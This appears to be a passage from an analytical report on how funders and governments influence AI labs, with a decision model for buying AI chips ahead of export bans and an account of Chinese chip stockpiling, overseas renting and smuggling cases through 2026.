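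Anthropic soon took Gulf money, naming Qatar's sovereign fund as a "significant" investor in its $13 billion round of September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The fund invested again in May 2026, its third consecutive round (QIA, 2026). There is no public evidence that either Gulf state has changed Anthropic's safety work, releases or publications. This is only modestly reassuring, because soft power would mostly work through decisions that Anthropic never had to announce. Anthropic's listing should weaken that soft power, since the company can now raise money from many more investors.

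### What have funders made labs do?

A parent company has the most direct power over a lab because it sets the budget, can replace the managers and can decide what the lab publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Three months later Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's votes, wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly, after years of promoting open release.

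A founder with a majority can keep releasing models for free after taking outside money. DeepSeek did, and its investors had given up the votes they might have used to object.

Venture investors and cloud companies influence a lab mostly by attaching conditions to their money. Google has offered to invest more in Anthropic if Anthropic meets certain targets, including revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to release models earlier and use more of its compute to serve customers. But no outside shareholder is publicly known to have ordered a leading lab to bring forward a release or cut safety spending.

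Labs can neglect safety work without such an order. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team studying how to control future AI systems. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, said safety had come second to products. OpenAI needed the same chips to develop products and serve customers, and it depended on those customers to raise more money.

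Governments can pressure a lab without owning any of it. In 2025, before the Chinese state had bought any shares in DeepSeek, Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips, and the resulting technical problems delayed a model, according to the Financial Times. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, a customer of Anthropic, wanted the company to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Some of Anthropic's investors contacted the Trump administration during the dispute, according to a Reuters report cited by The Information. They evidently thought their investment was at risk, but it is not known whether they also asked Anthropic to comply.

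## When is it worth buying chips before a ban?

A lab that expects an export ban can buy its chips early, but it then pays for hardware before it needs it and gives up the lower prices that chip makers would probably offer a year later. Buying early is worthwhile if a ban is likely enough, and how likely it must be depends partly on the lab's cost of capital.

### A simple decision model

Suppose a lab will need a certain amount of computing performance a year from now. It can buy the chips today or wait. The model has five terms, and all except p are fractions of today's price.

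| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Cost of capital: what lenders or investors want for a year's use of their money | 0.12 |
| g | Expected fall over the year in the price of the same performance, if no ban comes | 0.30 |
| u | Value of using the chips during the year, after running costs | 0 if idle, 0.20 if used |
| m | Premium after a ban: how far next year's price would exceed today's | 0.60 |
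| p | Chance that a ban takes effect within the year | – |

With today's price set at 1, the two choices cost:

buying now = 1 + r – u

waiting, on average = (1 – p)(1 – g) + p(1 + m) = 1 – g + p(g + m)

Buying now is cheaper when 1 + r – u is less than 1 – g + p(g + m). Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > (r + g – u) ÷ (g + m)

The top of the fraction is the extra cost of buying early if no ban comes. The bottom is the gap between next year's price with a ban and without one.

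If a lab buys $100 million of chips now and they sit idle for the year, they cost it $112 million, including the cost of capital. Waiting costs $70 million without a ban and $160 million with one. Buying now is cheaper on average only if the chance of a ban exceeds (112 − 70) ÷ (160 − 70), or about 47%. If the lab can use the chips at once and gets $20 million of value from them, the net cost of buying now falls to $92 million and the threshold to about 24%.

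Both thresholds can apply to a single purchase. A lab considering 10,000 chips may have enough work for only 5,000 of them. If it puts the chance of a ban at 35%, it should buy the 5,000 it can use and wait to buy the rest.

### Why cheap money favours early buying

Buying early ties up money for longer, so its value depends heavily on the cost of capital. The table varies only r and holds the other illustrative values fixed.

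| Cost of capital | Threshold, chips in use | Threshold, chips idle | Price multiple that justifies three years in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 39% | 3.4 |
| 12% | 24% | 47% | 4.1 |
| 25% | 39% | 61% | 5.7 |

If the chance of a ban is 30%, a lab whose cost of capital is 5% or 12% should buy the chips it can use, while one whose cost of capital is 25% should wait. Parent companies and state funds usually require lower returns than venture funds, so the labs they finance can justify buying early even when a ban is less likely.

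The last column assumes that a ban is certain and that the lab stores the chips unused for three years. By then, the same performance would cost only 34% of today's price in an open market. At a 12% cost of capital, storing chips saves money only if the banned lab would otherwise pay more than 4.1 times that open-market price. Few labs should stockpile for needs several years away unless they expect a severe ban and have a very low cost of capital.

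Economists studied a similar problem after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, for instance in Bergstrom, Loury and Persson (1985), *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves*. Behrens (1990), in *Optimal stockpiling policies for resource-dependent economies*, found that a country's best policy depends crucially on how freely it can borrow. Unlike stored oil, chips become obsolete and lose value every year, but they can also earn money the whole time.

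A low interest rate can also lead a lab to buy too many chips, if the lender charges 5% only because it ignores the risk that the chips will sit idle.

### What the prices of 2026 imply

The illustrative value of g is close to the historical average. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, so the price of the same performance fell about 33% a year (uncertainty range 26% to 40%). Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an older study, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for chips used in machine learning, which means the price of the same performance fell about 28% a year.

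The average is a poor guide to any single year, though. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A lab should use a high g just before a new generation arrives and a low one afterward.

In a shortage, g can be negative. The hourly rent of a B300, one of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, rose from $4.55 to $7.72 in the year to October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). Rents for the four-year-old H100 rose 22% in one month that summer (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Rents are not purchase prices, but these increases suggest that waiting for cheaper hardware was a bad bet in 2026. If the price of performance rises 10% over the year instead of falling, the threshold for idle chips drops from 47% to 4%.

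Rents also provide an estimate of u. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, puts the American factory price of a B300 server at about $550,000, or $69,000 for each of its eight chips. By late November the rent had fallen to $7.19 an hour per chip. At that rate, a chip that is busy 80% of the time would earn about $50,000 a year. Subtracting about $3,600 for the building, power and other running costs, as in the 10,000-chip cluster priced earlier, and dividing by the chip's price gives a u of about 0.68.

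Because u is greater than r and g combined, a lab with work for the chips should buy them even if it sees no chance of a ban. This value of u may be somewhat high, because advertised rents can exceed what customers pay. For the H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53, 29% above the transaction price, though the two samples are not directly comparable. Cutting the B300 rent to match would lower u to about 0.52, still more than r and g combined. At the rent of a year earlier, u would be 0.41, and the threshold would be low but no longer zero.

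The premium, m, is the hardest term to measure. Reporters compare the prices that black-market sellers in Shenzhen quote for B300 servers with the current American price, but m is the premium of next year's price over today's. If M is the premium over the current American price, then m = (1 + M)(1 – g) – 1, and the threshold becomes (r + g – u) ÷ (M(1 – g)). The table uses r = 0.12, g = 0.33, the $550,000 factory price, and the same cautious u of 0.20 for chips in use.

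| Date in 2026 | Asking price per server | Multiple of factory price | Threshold, chips in use | Threshold, chips idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5–7 million yuan | 1.5–1.9 | 41–75% | 75% or never |
| 10 October | Over 17 million yuan | 4.6 | 10% | 19% |
| Early December | $3 million | 5.5 | 8% | 15% |

The first two prices come from 财经杂志 and the last from 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. Some sellers had asked for up to $3.4 million in late November, according to Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

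The United States never allowed B300 sales to China, so these figures only approximate the premium on a chip that a lab could once buy legally. They are also asking prices in a market full of fraud. 财经杂志 followed a broker who spent nearly two months looking for servers and never closed a deal. One seller offered him a single server only if he also signed for eight to be delivered later. Even so, the change between April and October was so large that it probably reflects a real shortage. A lab that assumed a 60% premium would have badly underestimated the cost of being without chips.

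### Where the model goes wrong

After some bans, a lab may be unable to find chips at any price. The premium m should then be the lab's loss from going without them. If the chips are worth three times today's price to the lab, m is 2 and the threshold for chips in use falls from 24% to about 10%. Even when black-market prices are very high, m is limited because a lab will not pay more than the chips are worth to it or more than a substitute costs. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited by 方.

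A short ban does less harm, because the lab can wait for it to end. The H20 ban of 2025 lasted about three months. If half of all bans end that quickly and the delay does little harm, the lab needs to count only the longer bans, and the chance of a ban must reach 49% before buying early is worthwhile. Trump has said he might allow Blackwell sales in two to three years, once newer chips are out. If prices fall at the recent average rate, the same performance as a $550,000 server would by then cost about $165,000 to $250,000. A buyer who pays $3 million for that server today must earn nearly all of it back before then.

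*Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources* (Bahel, 2011) models embargoes whose start and length are both uncertain. In the model, the importing country has more reason to develop a substitute as its reserves run down. A Chinese lab with an ageing stock of Nvidia chips has a similar reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips.

Ordering chips protects the lab from a ban only once they arrive. In November 2026 new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks, according to Stan. Suppose delivery takes six months, the lab pays in full when it orders, and a ban is equally likely at any point in the year. Then half of the possible ban dates fall before delivery, and the lab gets only half a year's use from the chips. Even if the seller refunds cancelled orders, the threshold rises from 24% to 52%. The November 2026 rule included a conditional 30-day exemption for shipments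 already on the way, according to Morrison Foerster, but it did not protect orders still in the queue.

Losing support also makes early buying less attractive. Nvidia says it will not service B300 systems that reach China illegally, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). A lab that bought chips legally before a ban might also struggle to get replacement parts from abroad. If it buys 10% more chips as spares, its threshold rises to 37%. The threshold rises only to 31% if the lab would also need 10% more chips as spares when buying after the ban.

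Chips also need power and a building. If the site opens halfway through the year, u falls to 0.10 and the threshold rises to 36%. If it opens later, the threshold soon approaches 47%, the level for idle chips.

Buying early can turn out to be a mistake if a better chip becomes legal the next year. According to Epoch AI's figures, the H20 offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. When BIS began licensing the H200 in January 2026, the legal price of the same performance in China fell by roughly two-thirds, or about 60% after the 25% tariff. With g at 0.60, buying chips for immediate use is cheaper only if the chance of a ban is above 43%. The gap between the chips is smaller for a lab that mainly serves users, because the H20's fast memory suits that work. If the rules instead limit a buyer to the same chip at the same price, g is zero, and buying chips for immediate use is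 cheaper whatever the chance of a ban.

### Keeping the choice open

A lab that waits can see whether a ban comes, but by then it may be too late to buy. It would do better with a right to buy later at today's price. In the $100 million example, suppose the chance of a ban is 30%. Buying chips now for immediate use costs $92 million, and waiting costs $97 million on average. With a right to buy, the lab would pay $100 million after a ban and the market price of $70 million otherwise, an average of $79 million. That is $13 million less than buying now, so the lab should be willing to pay up to $13 million for the right.

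The right is useful only if the seller can still deliver after a ban. An American supplier's promise would probably lapse, but a Chinese cloud company with the chips already in its data centre could still deliver.

A lab can also keep its options open by securing a site and a power connection early. It can fill the building with whichever chips it can get, American or Chinese, and the site becomes obsolete more slowly than a server. If the site is ready, the lab can also use any chips it buys in a hurry as soon as they arrive.

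A company that buys chips before a ban can resell them, but a later control can force it to. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the remote-access rule of November 2026, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The owners had obtained the chips in time but then lost their customers. They had a good chance of finding other buyers because chips were scarce worldwide. A lab would be in a worse position if only one kind of customer wanted its chips.

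### What happens when buyers see a ban coming

An announcement raises p, and a known date also shortens the time an early buyer must hold the chips. If the possible ban is three months away instead of a year, the threshold for idle chips falls from 47% to about 17%, because the lab pays for only three months of capital and misses only three months of price declines.

Trade economists have measured how importers stock up before a possible tariff increase. Before China joined the World Trade Organization, the United States decided every year whether to renew its normal tariff rates for Chinese goods. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) found that imports rose before each decision and fell after renewal. The swing was 62% as large as the possible tariff increase, although importers put the chance of non-renewal at only about 3.2% a year.

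The model can explain why such a small risk mattered. If holding goods until the decision costs 1% of their price, and the tariff would add 30%, buying early saves money on average once the risk of the tariff exceeds 3.3%. In an earlier version of the study, Alessandria and colleagues found stronger stockpiling of goods that are easier to store. Chips keep well in storage but lose value quickly, so a distant threat should prompt less early buying of chips than an imminent one.

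Longer notice gives buyers more time to respond. *Tariff Front-Running* (Carreras-Valle and Lee, 2026) studies the American tariffs of 2018–2019, which came roughly a year after the investigations that led to them. Firms' imports and inventories began to rise a year before the tariffs. Firms also bought more of the same products from countries the tariffs did not target.

A regulator that wants to limit China's stock of chips therefore has a reason to act without warning. BIS put the November 2026 rule into force three days after filing it. The 90-day grace period let existing data centres keep using chips but not import more. The delivery queue also helped BIS, since a buyer facing a 26-week wait gains little from a few weeks' notice unless somebody nearby has the chip in stock.

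Because the rule came as a surprise, companies outside China had no chance to point out problems in the final text before it applied to them, and some had already bought chips for customers they could no longer serve. Surprise is also less effective when buyers have learned to expect new controls. A week before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers and that black-market prices had reached $2.8 million.

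Even a threat that is never carried out can make buyers purchase earlier, as the tariff votes did. A cap on quantities, such as the January 2026 limit on licensed sales to China, addresses this more directly, because buyers who expect a ban still cannot order more than the cap allows.

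## Who bought chips ahead of the rules, and what did they gain?

Chinese technology companies placed very large orders with Nvidia before the American bans of October 2023 and April 2025, but both times the ban came before Nvidia had delivered most of the chips. The chips that arrived stayed useful long after the bans. Other Chinese companies stocked up on memory, unfinished processors and chipmaking machines, which may have added more computing power than the early orders for finished chips.

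### A year of legal sales

Nvidia was able to introduce the A800 within weeks of the October 2022 rule because it didn't need to design a new chip. Gregory Allen (2025), a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told the House science committee that Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links to other chips. American officials had expected a chip for the Chinese market to take years. Former officials told Allen that the government had recognised the problem by December 2022, but it didn't act until October 2023.

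Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion over those twelve months, including graphics cards for games and other products. China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023). That revenue was about $33 billion over the period, so AI chips and related equipment probably brought in $6.5 billion to $8 billion from China.

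DeepSeek gained a lot from a small number of these chips. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. V3 came out in December 2024, fourteen months after the United States barred the H800. Some analysts suspected that DeepSeek had secretly used better chips, but Allen points out that much of V3's engineering makes sense only for chips with slow links between them.

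### The orders of August 2023

By August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 100,000 A800s, for delivery that year and another $4 billion worth for 2024, according to a Financial Times report carried by Malay Mail (2023). Chips were scarce everywhere, but experts told Qian's publication, Yicai, that the companies also feared tighter American rules. The experts thought ordering early would help because new export controls generally spared confirmed orders.

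When the US announced its October 2023 export rule, Nvidia had already delivered China's orders for 2023, but more than $5 billion of orders for 2024 were outstanding, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Lim (2023) in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*. Nvidia planned to ship some of these before the rule was due to take effect in mid-November. The US government then applied the rule immediately, and Nvidia had to cancel the orders unless it could get licences, Asia Business Daily reported. Some Chinese companies had ordered a different Nvidia chip, the L40S, as a safeguard, but Silicon UK's *Nvidia Shares Sink On Report Of $5bn China AI Chip Cancellations* reports that the government's directive covered that chip too.

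Nvidia lost little because it could send the chips to other customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Re-Allocate $5 Billion Worth of GPUs*. The Chinese buyers had to wait until the first half of 2024 for the much weaker H20.

### The H20 rush of 2025

Buyers began preparing for an H20 ban months before it came. Tencent increased its purchases of AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Early in 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May if possible. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* quotes a Chinese executive who said the whole industry had expected the ban. The companies also had an immediate use for the chips, because DeepSeek's models had become very popular that winter and Tencent had begun adding them to WeChat, its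 messaging app.

One of KrASIA's sources valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of chips in the first three months of the year. Nvidia's accounts fit the higher figure. Nvidia (2025) reported that, in the quarter when the ban began, it sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the 9 April start date and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. These amounts total $15.1 billion, and the buyers received about 30% of that.

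This time Nvidia bore much of the cost. It took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, arising from orders it had received before 9 April. It had first expected a charge of $5.5 billion. The charge cut its adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 71.3% to 61.0%. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia noted that the government had allowed no grace period for selling chips it had already made.

Most of the undelivered orders never came back. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under the H20 licences of August 2025, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. By then China's internet regulator had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their purchases, according to Liu's *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*. A company that waited because it correctly expected the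 American ban to be short would still have missed its chance to buy the chips.

KrASIA's figures imply a price of about $12,000 per H20, so $4.6 billion would have bought about 383,000 chips. The table compares these H20s with the A800s delivered in 2023.

| | A800s, 2023 | H20s, late January to 9 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Value delivered | $1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Chips delivered | About 100,000 | About 383,000 |
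| Number of H100s with the same total processing performance | 32,000 | 57,000 |
| Number of H100s with the same total memory bandwidth | 60,000 | 457,000 |
| Cost per H100 of processing performance | $32,000 | $80,000 |
| Orders not delivered | More than $5 billion | About $10.5 billion |

H20 buyers paid about two and a half times as much as A800 buyers for the same processing performance in training. But they mostly needed chips to serve users, and the H20 gave them more memory bandwidth per dollar.

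### How long did Tencent's stock last?

Tencent has told investors several times that it has enough chips. In November 2023 its president, Martin Lau, said it had enough H800s to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations", the South China Morning Post reported. In May 2025 he again said Tencent could train "a few more generations", according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*.

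Lau had a reason to reassure investors, and these statements are hard to test because the computing power used for a generation of models isn't fixed. He also said that Tencent was getting very good results from smaller clusters and moving away from the American belief in ever-larger training runs. A stock of chips lasts much longer if a company decides not to train larger models.

Tencent's cloud business was more constrained. In the same month as Lau's second statement, Wang Qi, a vice-president in the cloud unit, called limited chips and computing resources "the most severe problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Lau and Wang could both be right, because Tencent supplied its own products first and rented out only what remained. Lau acknowledged in November 2025 that cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage, according to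 Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*.

| Quarter | Tencent's capital spending (billion yuan) | Tencent's account of its chip supply |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 36.6 | It had bought more AI chips |
| January–March 2025 | 27.5 | Enough to train several more generations |
| April–June 2025 | 19.1 | Enough for training, and many options for inference |
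| July–September 2025 | 13.0 | Enough for its own use, but too few for cloud customers |
| October–December 2025 | 19.6 | – |
| January–March 2026 | 31.9 | The cloud unit had long lacked enough chips |

Tencent's capital spending includes buildings and ordinary servers, but its rise and fall fits a rush to buy chips before the H20 ban. The investment commentator Dolphin Research suggested that advance chip purchases might explain why spending in early 2025 was higher than expected. By the third quarter, spending had fallen by more than half, to the 13 billion yuan reported in Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion* reports that spending recovered in 2026 and that Tencent expected to use more Chinese chips in the second half of that year. The chip stockpile therefore seems to have covered Tencent's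 own needs for at least seven months after the ban, but not the growth of its cloud business.

The chips also earned money in the meantime. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 20%, or about 6 billion yuan, to 36 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025. In its *TCEHY Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, Tencent attributed most of the increase to earning more each time it showed an ad, mainly because AI had made people more likely to click. Tencent has an incentive to credit its AI spending, and not all of this AI ran on chips it had bought early. Even so, a company with over a billion users can quickly find uses for extra chips.

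### Memory and processor dies

A company can stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, and assemble them into AI chips later. Huawei did this on a large scale. Allen told Congress that before the January 2025 foundry rule, TSMC had made a "strategically significant quantity" of chips for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies.

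Physical evidence supports the claim that Huawei depended on foreign parts. In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights found that the critical components of Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, came from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited the finding in a letter to the US commerce secretary.

The size of the stocks is less certain. In a longer CSIS report of March 2025, Allen cited government sources who put the number of TSMC dies at more than 2 million. SemiAnalysis estimated the next month that Huawei had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 ban. Each 910C needs two dies and eight stacks:

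chips the memory could complete = 13 million ÷ 8 = 1.6 million

chips the TSMC dies could complete = 2 million ÷ 2 = 1 million

Huawei would therefore have had memory left over after using all the TSMC dies, which it could combine with dies from the Chinese foundry SMIC. Allen's sources say about 75% of chips survive assembly, which would reduce the total to about 1.2 million working chips if each failure also ruined the memory.

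On paper, a 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's processing performance, so the stored memory could support as much computing power as nearly a million H100s. That is about seventeen times the computing power of the H20s delivered in early 2025. This estimate probably overstates what Chinese labs gained, because Huawei may have used some of the memory in earlier chips, and Allen says a lack of compatible software has kept many Ascend chips from being fully used. But even a quarter of it would be several times what those H20s provided.

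### Chipmaking machines

Chinese chipmakers also bought machines before they needed them. Allen's industry sources said two of them, SiEn and Pensun, bought American equipment for etching, depositing and inspecting layers of material on silicon wafers. One source summed up the strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can". The purchases were legal because the companies said they would make only older types of chip. They didn't have enough customers to keep all the machines busy, and some never ran.

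SMIC needed this equipment because it couldn't legally import the American tools for its most advanced factory. It had bought enough lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, before Dutch controls began in 2023. It agreed to buy SiEn and Pensun's surplus in late 2024 and completed the deal in early 2025. SMIC then expected to produce 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. That would be enough for millions of Ascend 910Cs a year if it used them all for AI chips, though SMIC also makes phone and computer chips.

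Allen's account rests on unnamed sources, and SMIC may not have met its target. But if the account is right, the unused machines kept their value better than unused AI chips would have. Nvidia releases a better AI chip almost every year, while SMIC was still trying to expand a manufacturing process it had first used in 2021.

### Is there a rush before February 2027?

By early December 2026 there were no clear reports of Chinese companies rushing to buy chips before the remote-access rule's 17 February deadline. They have little opportunity to, because the rule's 90-day grace period doesn't allow new imports and its exemption for shipments already on their way ends on 21 December.

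Nvidia had already halted direct sales to China, and overseas customers have been pulling back. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. A Chinese lab that already rents a large overseas cluster has more reason to run its biggest jobs before February than to order hardware.

### Who gained?

The clearest winners were companies that received their chips and had a use for them. DeepSeek trained a leading model on its H800s, and Tencent used its stockpile for both training and advertising. Companies whose orders Nvidia cancelled may have got their money back, but they had to use weaker chips or wait.

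Some buyers received their chips and still did badly. In 2023 and 2024, local governments and companies with little experience of AI joined a rush to build data centres across China. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing two Chinese publications, that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from about $4.25 to $1.77 per chip-hour, which also suggests there was too much capacity.

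Many of the new sites were in remote areas with cheap power. This suited long training runs, but demand was moving towards serving users, who need quick responses. Some owners had also bought a mix of chips that didn't work well together. During the same months, large internet companies were asking Nvidia for a million more chips, so the country had both a shortage and a surplus.

The 2026 shortage probably rescued some of these owners. Rents for H100s rose sharply that summer, so owners who still had working H100 clusters could expect to find renters. Owners of older chips in badly connected buildings had less to offer.

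## How do Chinese labs get computing power after a ban?

A Chinese lab that can't import the chips it wants can rent them abroad, buy smuggled ones, use Chinese chips, or design its models to need less computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing power China had obtained from each source of chips by early 2026, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is enough hardware to do as much arithmetic per second as one H100.

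| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |

The total of about 2.8 million closely matches a separate ChinaTalk estimate of how much computing power China's AI models need. The match supports the total, but not the breakdown by source.

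### Renting abroad

A Chinese company needs a licence to buy advanced American chips even for a data centre in Malaysia, so it usually leases them from an owner that isn't Chinese. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in South-East Asia under such leases. The Information reported that ByteDance has also rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle inside the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have allowed this for strategic reasons, since renting brought business to American companies and gave officials some view of what Chinese companies were doing.

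One of the largest known deals is ByteDance's with Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reports that ByteDance would use about 36,000 B200 chips, worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani had previously operated about $100 million of hardware. The cluster would be 108 times the size at which a data centre serving Chinese companies now needs a US licence. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia that a local phone company had bought for about $100 million.

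Chinese law is probably a bigger obstacle to training on foreign clusters than the delay in sending data over long distances. Companies can't move private data out of the country, as Fudzilla notes, so a lab that wants to train on its Chinese users' data must do it in China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use foreign clusters for large training runs because of the delay, but this is unconvincing, because the chips in a training run need fast links to each other, not to engineers in China.

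Labs that rent chips also have less control than labs that own them. Tom’s Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* points out that tenants may have to share capacity and wait for the operator to install new chips.

### Who paid for the data centres?

Most South-East Asian data centres belong to landlords who borrow from banks. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, counts $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared by several lenders) since 2023. Banks from the region supplied 31% of this, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Fifteen Chinese banks also pledged $18.9 billion towards a ByteDance loan of about $29.5 billion, reportedly for data centres in the region.

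Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant. Many tenants are unknown, so the share could be as high as 63%. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, so they are a better guide to the landlords' risk than to Chinese labs' supply of chips.

Malaysia approved about US$30 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of its total approved investment, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen" because of the November rule. Some of that capacity was speculative anyway, since operators had reserved electricity in anticipation of Chinese demand.

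Lenders reacted within days. Four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad provide 23% of China's computing power in 2026, while ChinaTalk puts the share at 36%. Garcia Herrero says about two-thirds of the rental demand is for South-East Asia. Losing access to the whole region would therefore reduce China's computing power by 15% to 24%. The actual loss should be smaller, because BIS may license some data centres, and small clusters and recommender systems need no licence. But the Institute for Progress had expected the rented share to reach 32% in 2027, so the rule also threatens Chinese companies' main source of growth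 in computing power.

### Smuggled chips

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they assign a range of likely values to each unknown, based on reported cases, and run thousands of simulations. Using this method, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk's similar simulation for 2025 gives a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents, up from 240,000 before news of an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Because that one case raised ChinaTalk's estimate by 30%, the estimate is only a rough guide.

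US prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The cases involve billions of dollars of alleged smuggling. In one case, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, a small part of the estimated total.

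The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

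Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department's investigators stopped work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department, while the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) links it to Nvidia. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang.

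On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Anyone selling them goods covered by US export rules now needs a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November.

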